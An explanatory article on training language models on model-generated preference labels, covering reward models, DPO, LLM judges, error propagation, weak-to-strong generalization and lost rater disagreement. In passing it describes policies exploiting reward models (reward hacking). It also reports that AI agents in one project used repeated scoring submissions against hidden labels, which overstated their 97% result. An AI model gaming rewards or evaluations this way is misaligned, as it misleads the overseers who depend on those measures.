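# Training AI on a model of human preferences instead of human judgments

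## From human judgments to data made by a model of them

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records late in training to turn a program that continues text into an assistant whose answers people want. People made the records in the first successful projects of this kind, but models now make many of them. Either a model fitted to earlier human choices compares the responses, or a general-purpose language model compares them by following written instructions. Developers then train another model on the results. This training data is at least one step removed from the people whose preferences it is meant to reflect, and sometimes two or three.

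### From a wool jumper to a training set

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. This person wants a clean jumper that still fits. A developer cannot put that into a training set, so they show two answers to a paid rater. One answer is three sentences long: blot the stain, use cold water, and use a detergent made for wool. The other is a tidy ten-step list, but step six uses hot water, which shrinks wool. The rater has a minute for the task, has never washed wool by hand, and picks the list.

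The rater's choice is a human judgment, meaning a recorded choice or rating by a person. Here it is a poor proxy for what the jumper's owner values. The developer uses many thousands of such choices to fit a preference model, which is any model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The model learns whatever patterns the choices contain, so if raters mostly pick relevant and correct answers but also have a weakness for tidy lists, it will reproduce both tendencies. The developer then runs the preference model on new pairs of answers that no person will read, about grease on silk or curry on cotton, and stores its choices. Finally, the developer trains the policy, the language model that is supposed to produce preferred responses, on the stored choices. The policy may then answer the next question about wool with a tidy list that includes using hot water.

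A human judgment is a first-order proxy for what people value. A signal taken from a model of human judgments, such as a score or a choice, is a second-order proxy. If someone fits a new model to that signal, the new model is a third-order proxy, and so on. This numbering is descriptive, not established terminology, and a higher number does not by itself mean a worse signal. The closest existing phrase is "a proxy for a proxy", which Lambert uses for benchmark accuracy in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback. Lambert means something slightly different, that how well a preference model predicts held-out choices is a proxy for how good a policy it will produce.

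Researchers often overlook the step from values to judgments. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Two readers scored each paper and agreed about 85% of the time on the question about preferences, so the 82% figure is fairly reliable. Only 29 papers reported how many human raters they used, mostly fewer than 100. That count is less reliable because the readers agreed on it only 64% of the time. The sample consists of highly cited papers that build on four founding works, so it describes the influential literature, not what companies do.

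### Scores, policies and judges

The usual unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Raters often give more detail. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. But Lambert notes that nearly everyone reduces the answers to chosen and rejected before training.

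To get from pairs to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \text{probability of choosing } y_w \text{ over } y_l \;=\; \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

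If the ten-step list has a score of 2 and the short answer a score of 1, the formula predicts that raters will pick the list 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

A reward model is a preference model that gives each response such a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe how to build one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, and also, as Lambert points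 out, the rater's culture and the screen on which the rater saw the two answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Left to itself this process drifts. The reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and outside that range some text will score highly that no rater would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the policy they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

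$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy would rarely write. The constant $\tau$ determines how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting policy.

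Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\tau \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term, $\tau \log Z(x)$, that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing but the difference. So the developer can write the formula directly in terms of the policy and minimize

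$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

over the preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the starting policy as the baseline for both. The reward model has not really gone away. The policy itself now contains one, since its log-ratios play the part of scores.

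A reward model can also improve answers without further training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With sixteen responses, the one kept is on average at about the 94th percentile of the policy's responses, as ranked by the reward model. Increasing n finds better responses, but also more that the reward model scores incorrectly.

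The model can also be a prompted judge, a language model that receives a prompt, one or more responses and written instructions, and returns a score or a choice. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which documents a family of open Japanese models, the judge's instructions call for a whole number from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. Using a prompted judge in place of human raters in RLHF is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Liu, Shi and Sun describe this statistically as replacing the human probability of preferring one response with a model's probability. The later steps can stay the same.

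A prompted judge is only loosely a model of human judgments, because its users have usually not fitted it to human choices on the task at hand. Its verdicts depend on the human writing in its training text, any preference data its makers used, and the instructions, which express one developer's idea of a good response. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly lists trained reward models and language-model judges as separate kinds of proxy reward. Counting a judge's verdict as a second-order proxy is a convention that may understate its distance from human judgments, since the judge's makers may have trained it on the verdicts of an earlier judge.

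### What changes when the labels are frozen

Ordinary RLHF already optimizes a second-order proxy, because the policy learns from scores given by a model of the raters rather than from the raters' own judgments. Someone who objects to model-made labels because they are "not human" should therefore have the same objection to most RLHF since it began. DPO on human choices is more direct, because the policy learns from a first-order proxy.

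In RLHF, the reward model scores each new response as the policy writes it. A developer who instead stores the reward model's verdicts as data and fits another model to them loses information. A stored pair usually records which response scored higher but not by how much, so a near-tie looks the same as a large difference. The labels also cover only the responses that existed at the time of labelling, and as training changes the policy, it starts to write responses that the labels don't cover. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes on this basis between standard DPO, which uses a fixed set of pairs, and online variants, which keep generating new ones. The newly fitted model also adds its own errors to those already in the labels.

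Freezing the data also has advantages. Before training starts, the developer can read the stored data set, filter it, count how often the longer answer wins, or send a few hundred pairs to people for checking. The policy also cannot keep trying new responses on the reward model until a bad one scores well.

### Four ways of making the data

**A reward model labels pairs for DPO.** *BEACON* (2025) uses a simple recipe. A seven-billion-parameter policy writes sixteen responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If all sixteen scores are equal, the developers drop the prompt. They then run DPO and repeat the cycle with the updated policy, so the labels stay fixed for only one round. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same procedure for writing tasks, using a reward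 model trained in-house, but people built and annotated its instruction-following pairs by hand.

A language model prompted to act as a judge can do the same job. For LLM-jp-4, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score them. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, and they discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models and 144,131 for the larger.

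In all these cases the policy learns from a second-order proxy. DPO also makes the policy an implicit reward model, which is a third-order proxy because it is fitted to second-order labels. Had the jumper question gone through this process, the raters' bias toward lists would have passed into the reward model, then into the choice of "best of sixteen", and then into the policy's log-ratios.

**A judge labels pairs of responses to train a separate reward model.** This is the original form of RLAIF. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model sees a prompt, two responses and a principle from a written list, and picks the response that fits the principle better. These picks are used to train a reward model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. The policy therefore learns from a model of the judge, which is itself a stand-in for people.

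Skywork AI, a Chinese company, has used the method on a far larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people labeled a "gold" set of pairs under a strict protocol. Language models then produced "silver" labels for many more pairs, guided by similar gold examples in their prompts. The team trained the reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones to find the kinds of pair it got wrong, so that the next round could concentrate on those. After eight rounds and roughly a million pairs, a second stage extended the curation to tens of millions of public pairs with no further human annotation. The final training set held 26 million pairs. People steer this process but don't write most of the labels, so a developer who uses the finished reward model to label pairs for DPO is training the policy on a third-order signal.

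The chain can be longer by design. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one strong model as the "gold-standard judge", trains smaller judges on its annotations, and then trains policies on the smaller judges. The policies learn from a third-order proxy even if the gold-standard judge is accepted as a good model of people.

**A reward model or judge selects the responses for fine-tuning.** This is best-of-n with the selected responses saved for training. The policy, or a stronger model, writes responses, and the scorer filters out the poor ones. Ordinary fine-tuning then raises the probability of the remaining responses. For LLM-jp-4, the developers had gpt-oss-120b rate each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and kept only responses with full marks on all five. For 50,000 mathematics prompts from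 one source, 27,040 responses written at the low reasoning setting passed this and two other filters.

The policy learns from a second-order proxy here as well, but its training data has no labels marking answers as better or worse, and no rejected responses to compare with. The preference shows only in which responses are missing. A reader of the final data set would see good answers about laundry, nearly all of them lists, and no sign that they had been filtered.

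**Simulated annotators or users answer in place of people.** A simulated annotator is a language model that gives the answer a human rater would have given, sometimes in the role of a particular kind of person, such as a parent in a hurry. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) provides an unusually clean example of this substitution. It takes 155,577 comparisons that visitors to the Arena website had made between chatbot responses, has Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs, and uses both sets to train reward models. The two data sets have the same format, but a policy trained directly on the simulated choices learns from a second-order proxy instead of the first-order proxy that the human choices provide. Training the policy through a reward model adds one order in either case.

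Simulated users supply questions rather than judgments. For LLM-jp-4, a model wrote the second user turn in many of the training conversations, so the policy trains on a model's predictions of what people ask next. This changes what the preferences are about, but it does not raise the order of the proxy.

Some current data fit none of these descriptions. One example is the data for Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that half of Olmo 3's 250,000 main DPO pairs came from a pipeline in which GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers among responses from 23 open models. The other half had no judge. A response from a model with 32 billion parameters counted as chosen and one from a model with 0.6 billion as rejected, a rule that *Olmo 3* (2025) calls a heuristic. The assumption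 that the bigger model writes the better answer replaces human judgment there. That assumption is probably right most of the time, but it is hard to say what order of proxy it is.

### Why developers do this, and how often

The obvious reason to use a model's judgments instead of people's is cost. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from a strong model costs less than one cent. At those prices, labeling 150,000 pairs costs at least $150,000 with people and less than $1,500 with a model. Human data is also slow to collect, and some of it is wasted. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. A developer who prompts a model to judge can instead rewrite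 the instructions and run the job again.

The other appeal of model-made preference data is consistency. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and model-made data are "low-noise and high-bias", meaning that people's mistakes vary while a model tends to repeat the same one. Smart and colleagues found papers that even treated people as an unreliable source on their own preferences, as well as expensive and slow. They call the resulting trend "alignment without humans" and regard it as a loss because it leaves people fewer ways to contest a model's values.

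Licences can limit the choice of labelling model. Before considering quality, the LLM-jp-4 developers ruled out labels from GPT, Claude and Llama models because those models' terms restrict or complicate the release of anything trained on their output.

Openly documented models are routinely trained on preference data made by a model. LLM-jp-4, Olmo 3 and Index SLM all relied on such data in 2025 and 2026, in sets of roughly 100,000 to 260,000 pairs, though Index SLM mixed in human annotation. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in the field. It is less clear how much the large commercial developers use model-made data. Lambert says they still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic comparisons find that synthetic preference data perform about as well. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF,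 that one major provider uses Constitutional AI, and that there is little transparency about the process. There is no public figure for the share of a leading commercial model's labels that people made.

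## How errors add up from one stage to the next

Each stage between people and the trained policy can lose information, add mistakes or remove them. The total error depends heavily on whether each stage's mistakes are related to those of the stage before.

### A limit on what model-made labels can contain

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to 10,000 human choices and then uses it to label a million new pairs. The new labels add no information about people beyond what was already in the reward model, even though there are a hundred times as many labels as human choices.

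Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. Let $H$ be human judgments, $M$ the preference model and $L$ the labels it writes. If the labels depend on human judgments only through the model, then

$$I(H;L) \;\le\; I(H;M)$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The proof splits the information that the model and its labels jointly hold about human judgments in two ways:

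$$I(H;M) + I(H;L\mid M) \;=\; I(H;L) + I(H;M\mid L)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has the model learns nothing more about human judgments from its labels. The last term on the right can't be negative, so $I(H;L)$ can't exceed $I(H;M)$. By the same argument, a new model trained only on the labels holds no more information about human judgments than the labels do.

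Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove a version of this for statistical estimates. If synthetic data is generated from a sample of real data alone, adding any amount of it to the sample contributes no Fisher information, which determines how precisely an unbiased method can estimate something. They compare this to the bootstrap, in which a statistician repeatedly redraws from the same sample. Redrawing from 200 survey answers a million times reveals no more about the public than the 200 answers did.

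This is a narrower limit than it may seem, because few models in practice know only what one set of human choices taught them. A language model used as a judge has read a great deal of laundry advice. It may know that hot water shrinks wool, and so reject the ten-step list that the hurried rater picked. The inequality allows this, since $M$ includes everything the labelling model learned from any source. The student, meaning the model trained on the labels, may have outside knowledge too. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, add a term for such knowledge. If $S$ is any signal that reaches the student from elsewhere, the limit on what the student can learn becomes

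$$I(H;L,S) \;=\; I(H;L) + I(H;S\mid L)$$

The second term is the information about people that the outside signal contains and the labels don't. It could come from pretraining, from a program that tests code, or from a few fresh human judgments. Developers can also put their own knowledge into the data. Dale and colleagues give the example of rotating training images to teach a model that orientation doesn't matter. With preference data, developers can similarly show each pair of responses in both orders, so that a model learns to ignore which came first.

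### Multiplying agreement rates and correlations

The inequality shows that information can't grow along a closed chain, but not how fast it shrinks. Calculating the rate requires an assumption about the errors, and the simplest is that each stage errs independently of the stages before it.

Suppose a human label is right 75% of the time, meaning that the rater picks the response that better serves what people value. A preference model matches the rater's choice 80% of the time. With only two responses, the model's label is right if the rater was right and the model agrees, or if the rater was wrong and the model disagrees:

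$$0.75\times 0.80 + 0.25\times 0.20 = 0.65$$

For longer chains, it is quicker to convert each rate $p$ into an edge over coin-flipping, $2p-1$, and multiply the edges. The rates here, 75% and 80%, give edges of 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.3, or 65% accuracy. If a developer then runs DPO on the labels and the policy's implicit reward model matches them 90% of the time, the edge falls to $0.3\times 0.8=0.24$, or 62% accuracy. That is only 12 points better than chance, although every individual rate is at least 75%.

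Correlations between scores multiply directly. Suppose that true value, the rater's score, the preference model's score and the student's score all follow bell curves, with correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 from each to the next. The correlation between true value and the student's score is then

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.576$$

This has a concrete cost in best-of-n sampling. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who could select on true value would gain all of that. Selecting on a correlated score gains that amount times the correlation:

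| Score used to pick the best of 16 | Correlation with true value | Average gain in true value (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1.77 |
| Human judgment | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| Preference model | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| Student fitted to the preference model | 0.576 | 1.02 |

A developer using the student's score could match the human result by sampling between 80 and 90 responses per prompt instead of 16. But this assumes that the bell-curve relationship still holds among the very highest scores, where reward models are least reliable.

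### When stages share their mistakes

The 65% figure assumes that the model agrees with the rater equally often whether the rater is right or wrong. Without that assumption, a model with 80% agreement could be right anywhere from 55% of the time, if it disagrees with the rater only where the rater is right, to 95% of the time, if it disagrees only where the rater is wrong. Similarly, two successive correlations of 0.8 are compatible with an overall correlation anywhere from 0.28 to 1.

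Where a model is likely to fall in that range depends on the kind of mistakes the raters made. Suppose they chose correctly on 75 of 100 pairs, and all 25 mistakes came from favoring tidy lists. A preference model that has learned the raters' habits perfectly will match them on all 100 pairs and be right on 75. If the 25 mistakes were instead random lapses of attention, no model could predict them. The best possible model would pick the better response every time, so it would match the raters on only 75 pairs but be right on all 100. A developer who tests preference models by how well they predict human choices would give the first model a perfect score and the second only 75%.

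Agreement among several models has the same weakness. Developers often have a number of judges label each pair and keep the label only if most of them agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much such agreement is worth. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between any two of them, they carry about as much statistical information as

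$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. The team built ten judges from five open models, each with two styles of prompt, and measured an average correlation of 0.21. The ten were worth about 3.5. By the same formula, no number of further judges with that correlation could bring the total above 5. Three leading commercial models were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them worth 1.4 judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more similar errors.

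The better judges can still be a good choice. A majority vote of the three commercial models was right on 93% of the pairs, the best result of any group on that data set. The formula measures how much confidence their agreement justifies, not how often they are right.

### How a fitted model can beat its own labels

Random mistakes are easier to handle because they average out. If raters independently pick the better response to a prompt 75% of the time, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of nine 95%. Few data sets have nine judgments per pair, but a reward model gets a similar effect by pooling similar pairs. A model fitted to a thousand questions about washing wool, for example, learns the raters' general tendency and averages out most of their individual mistakes. It may then label a new pair more accurately than a typical rater would. This is consistent with the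 data-processing inequality, which limits the model to the total information in the data, because each new label draws on thousands of old ones.

Pooling judgments increases errors when raters are wrong more often than right. If 60% of raters choose wrongly because of a hot-water step, a single rater is right 40% of the time, but a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such choices will get this kind of pair wrong almost every time.

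Li and colleagues describe a judge that was noisy but still useful for training. It checked responses against a list of requirements, such as a word limit, and gave a reward only if a response met all of them. The team had it score 1,000 responses 16 times each, and all 16 runs agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the responses. Reinforcement learning with this judge still produced a policy that did well on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to random flips canceling out over many training steps, while the difference between good and bad responses consistently pushed the policy in the same direction. The 24% figure probably makes the judge sound less reliable than it was, though. If each response had five requirements and the judge gave its usual verdict on each one 98% of the time, all 80 verdicts would be free of flips for only 20% of responses.

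### Weak-to-strong generalization

The best-known case of a model outperforming its labels is a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues. To simulate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves, they trained a model at the level of GPT-4 on labels written by a model at the level of GPT-2. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, although it was trained only to fit the weaker model's labels.

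The standard set-up has three models. The weak teacher trains on correct labels and then labels new examples. The strong student trains on the teacher's labels. A copy of the strong model trains on correct labels, to show what it could have achieved. Researchers report the share of the gap that the student closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{copy trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

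For preference data, the teacher is a labelling model and the student is the next model in the chain. A positive result means the student, a third-order proxy, can be better than the second-order proxy it learned from.

Much of the gain presumably comes from what the strong model learned in pretraining, which is an outside signal in Li and colleagues' sense. But theorists have also found gains in simple mathematical models with no pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an inequality that shows how this can happen:

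$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - (\text{misfit} - \varepsilon)$$

Misfit is how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels. A student that copies every label has no misfit and does not improve on the teacher. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is small when the student departs from the labels mostly where they are wrong, and in that case the student does improve on the teacher.

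A student might avoid learning its teacher's errors in particular for several reasons, one of which is that its training stops early. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyze a simple image-recognition network that learns from a still simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's mistakes early in training, but further training can make it worse again. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* considers a student with no advantage over its teacher, which has the same capacity and trains until it fits the labels completely. The paper proposes that this student can't reproduce the teacher exactly because it has a limited number of labels.

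In theory, a student model can have much lower error than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which only the last layer is trained and the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error by a factor of ten reduces the student's by a factor of about a hundred. The paper also identifies conditions where the improvement is smaller or disappears.

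Results on real preference data are more modest. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models (the teachers) on six preference data sets, had them label new pairs, and trained larger reward models (the students) on those labels. They used two families of open models, Llama and Qwen. With the basic method, the student predicted the data set's own labels better than its teacher in nine of twelve cases, by 0.5 to 4.9 percentage points. In the other three cases, all in the Qwen family, the student did worse by 0.4 to 3.1 points. The Qwen teachers were often nearly as good as the larger model trained on the original labels, which left little to gain.

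Le and colleagues stress that the students did much worse on data sets they hadn't trained on. On average they fell 6.4 points short of a strong model trained on that data set's own labels, compared with 1 point on the data sets they had trained on. The team estimates that weak supervision accounts for only about 1.2 points of the larger shortfall, and that the rest would remain if the students had trained on the original labels instead of the weak ones. The students also beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data. These results support a small but fairly consistent gain, but they only measure how well the students predict recorded preferences, so they can't show whether a student avoided a bias that the raters had.

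How much a student gains depends a lot on the training method. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project at Anthropic, two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on chat preference data, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents recovered 97% after a combined 800 hours on the same problem. Several of the agents' methods targeted random error. One kept only the half of the training examples whose labels agreed with those of similar examples, using the strong model's internal representations to measure similarity. It recovered 75% of the gap.

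The 97% overstates what weak labels alone can do. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the hidden correct labels helped guide their choice of method. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

### Error that more labels cannot remove

Averaging many labels does not remove an error they all share. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but a labelling model picks the shorter one only 50% of the time. A developer who collects a million of its labels will get an estimate very close to 50%, which is still about 10 percentage points too low.

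A small human sample has the opposite problem. It is right on average, but any one sample may be off by chance. With $n$ people, the typical error in the estimated share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24}{n}}$$

For 24 people this is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.10$, the same as the model's error. So for estimating this share, unlimited model-made labels are about as accurate as 24 human ones, which might cost between $24 and $240 at Lambert's prices. The equivalent number of human labels rises quickly as the model improves, to 96 when the model is off by 5 points and 2,400 when it is off by 1 point.

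In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) turn this kind of reasoning into a measurement. They had eight language models answer survey questions that people had already answered, then looked for the largest number of simulated answers that could be used to compute a reliable confidence interval. Past that number, the interval becomes so narrow around the model's average that it misses the human average on too many questions. On questions about American public opinion, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of any model. On school mathematics, where the models had to predict how often pupils would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 or fewer. The standard is strict because the interval has to contain the human average on about 95% of questions, so the results mostly reflect the questions on which a model does worst.

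In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) compared people and models more directly, using 15 questions from the World Values Survey in four countries. They checked how often the average answer of a random sample of people was closer to the full survey's average than the simulated answers were. One person was closer in 47.5% of cases, two in 60.8%, 16 in over 86% and 128 in 97.6%. The break-even point was between one and two people. That is far below 58, but the questions, models and standards all differ. Neither team studied choices between chatbot responses, so the exact numbers don't carry over to preference labels. The general pattern, in which adding people kept helping but adding simulated answers stopped helping, should still apply.

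Whether to use model-made labels then comes down to comparing two errors. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single human judgment and $b$ the systematic error that the model adds. As a guide to what people would choose, unlimited model-made labels beat $n$ human ones if

$$b^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If the target is what people value, the raters' own systematic error $B$ matters as well, and the condition becomes

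$$(B+b)^2 < B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose the shorter answer would serve 65% of people better. The raters' figure of 60% is then 5 points too low, and the model's 50% is 15 points too low. The model's labels now estimate the right figure only as well as 12 human labels would. If the right figure were 55%, the raters would be 5 points too high and the model 5 points too low, so no number of human labels would give a better estimate than the model's.

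The same test applies to individual labels. Suppose the raters mislabel 25 of 100 pairs, 15 because they favor lists and 10 because their attention lapses. A preference model that repeats the first 15 mistakes but avoids the other 10 produces better labels than the raters did, as long as it adds fewer than 10 systematic mistakes of its own.

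## Disagreement and uncertainty that model-made labels leave out

Two raters may choose differently and both be right about what they want. A person who has washed wool for years may prefer three sentences of advice on how to do it, while a beginner may prefer ten steps. Pooling many judgments averages out real differences like this one along with random mistakes, and model-made labels often don't show that raters differed.

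### How often raters disagree, and why

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two data sets of human judgments. Four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, and three to five people rated each of 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. On 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

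Three of the researchers then read 50 divided pairs from each set to find out why annotators disagreed. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable reading were also common causes. Errors in a response, which a careful rater should catch, played a part in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. These figures are rough because the readers agreed with each other only moderately, but they suggest that most disagreement in these data comes from differences in taste rather than inattention. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large differences between groups of annotators on individual items, so it also matters whom a developer hires.

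### How 55% becomes 100%

Suppose a developer asks 100 people to compare two answers, and 55 prefer answer A to answer B. The developer has a record of this split, but it disappears in three steps.

The developer starts by fitting a reward model to the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score difference that best fits a 55% share is

$$d=\log\frac{0.55}{0.45}\approx 0.20$$

The difference between two responses' scores shows what share of people prefer each one, but not why. A difference of 0.20 could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that 55 of 100 people strongly prefer A and the other 45 strongly prefer B.

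Next, the developer stores the model's choice from the pair as a hard label, with no probability attached. The label is "A", just as it would be if 99 people had preferred A.

When people prefer A to B about 55% of the time, a hundred human judgments include about 45 votes for B, but a hundred of the model's labels include none. The human judgments support a score difference of about 0.20 between A and B. A student trained on the model's labels will learn a larger difference, because increasing it always makes those labels more probable. Once the student predicts A with 99% confidence, the difference is 4.6, about 23 times what the human judgments support.

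Real reward models do worse than this example at the first step. Zhang and colleagues trained several on the two data sets and tested whether a small score difference was a sign of a divided pair. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller difference than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5, and the reward models, including two large public ones, got between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's should in principle have helped but didn't, so presumably the models could not predict from the text which pairs would divide people.

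Reward models also match people less well when a question has several good answers. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators estimated, for 150 pairs of responses, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between their estimates and the predictions of a popular open reward model was 0.80 for questions with one correct answer, such as the capital of France, and 0.57 for questions with several, such as the best season of the year. The abstract also reports a weak match when the two responses are paraphrases of each other, but the paper's results don't support this, since the correlation was about the same for near-identical responses (0.63) as for the rest (0.64). All these figures depend on three people's guesses about what others would choose.

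Prompted judges can be just as decisive. Zhang and colleagues found that on MultiPref, a judge that could declare a tie named a winner for 73.8% of pairs on which raters were divided and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for divided pairs (57.3%) than for agreed pairs (64.6%). When people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge usually favored compliance, choosing the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

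### AlpacaFarm: GPT-4 in place of a crowd

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early experiment on what changes when a consistent judge replaces a group of people. The Stanford team wanted a cheap simulator of human raters for testing training methods. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LaMA, had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions, and collected labels from models and a small group of crowdworkers. Human labels cost about $300 per 1,000, compared with $6 for the final simulator. The crowdworkers had qualified by agreeing with the researchers on a test, which probably narrowed the range of opinion. The crowdworkers marked one response as only slightly better in about 18% of pairs, but the team converted these into ordinary hard labels before training.

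By the usual test, GPT-4 was about as good as a person. With a single prompt, it matched the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, while another person matched that majority on 66%. But variability, meaning how often one label differed from the majority of three labels from the same source, was 0.35 for people and only 0.10 for GPT-4. So when GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority, it mostly did so on the same pairs each time.

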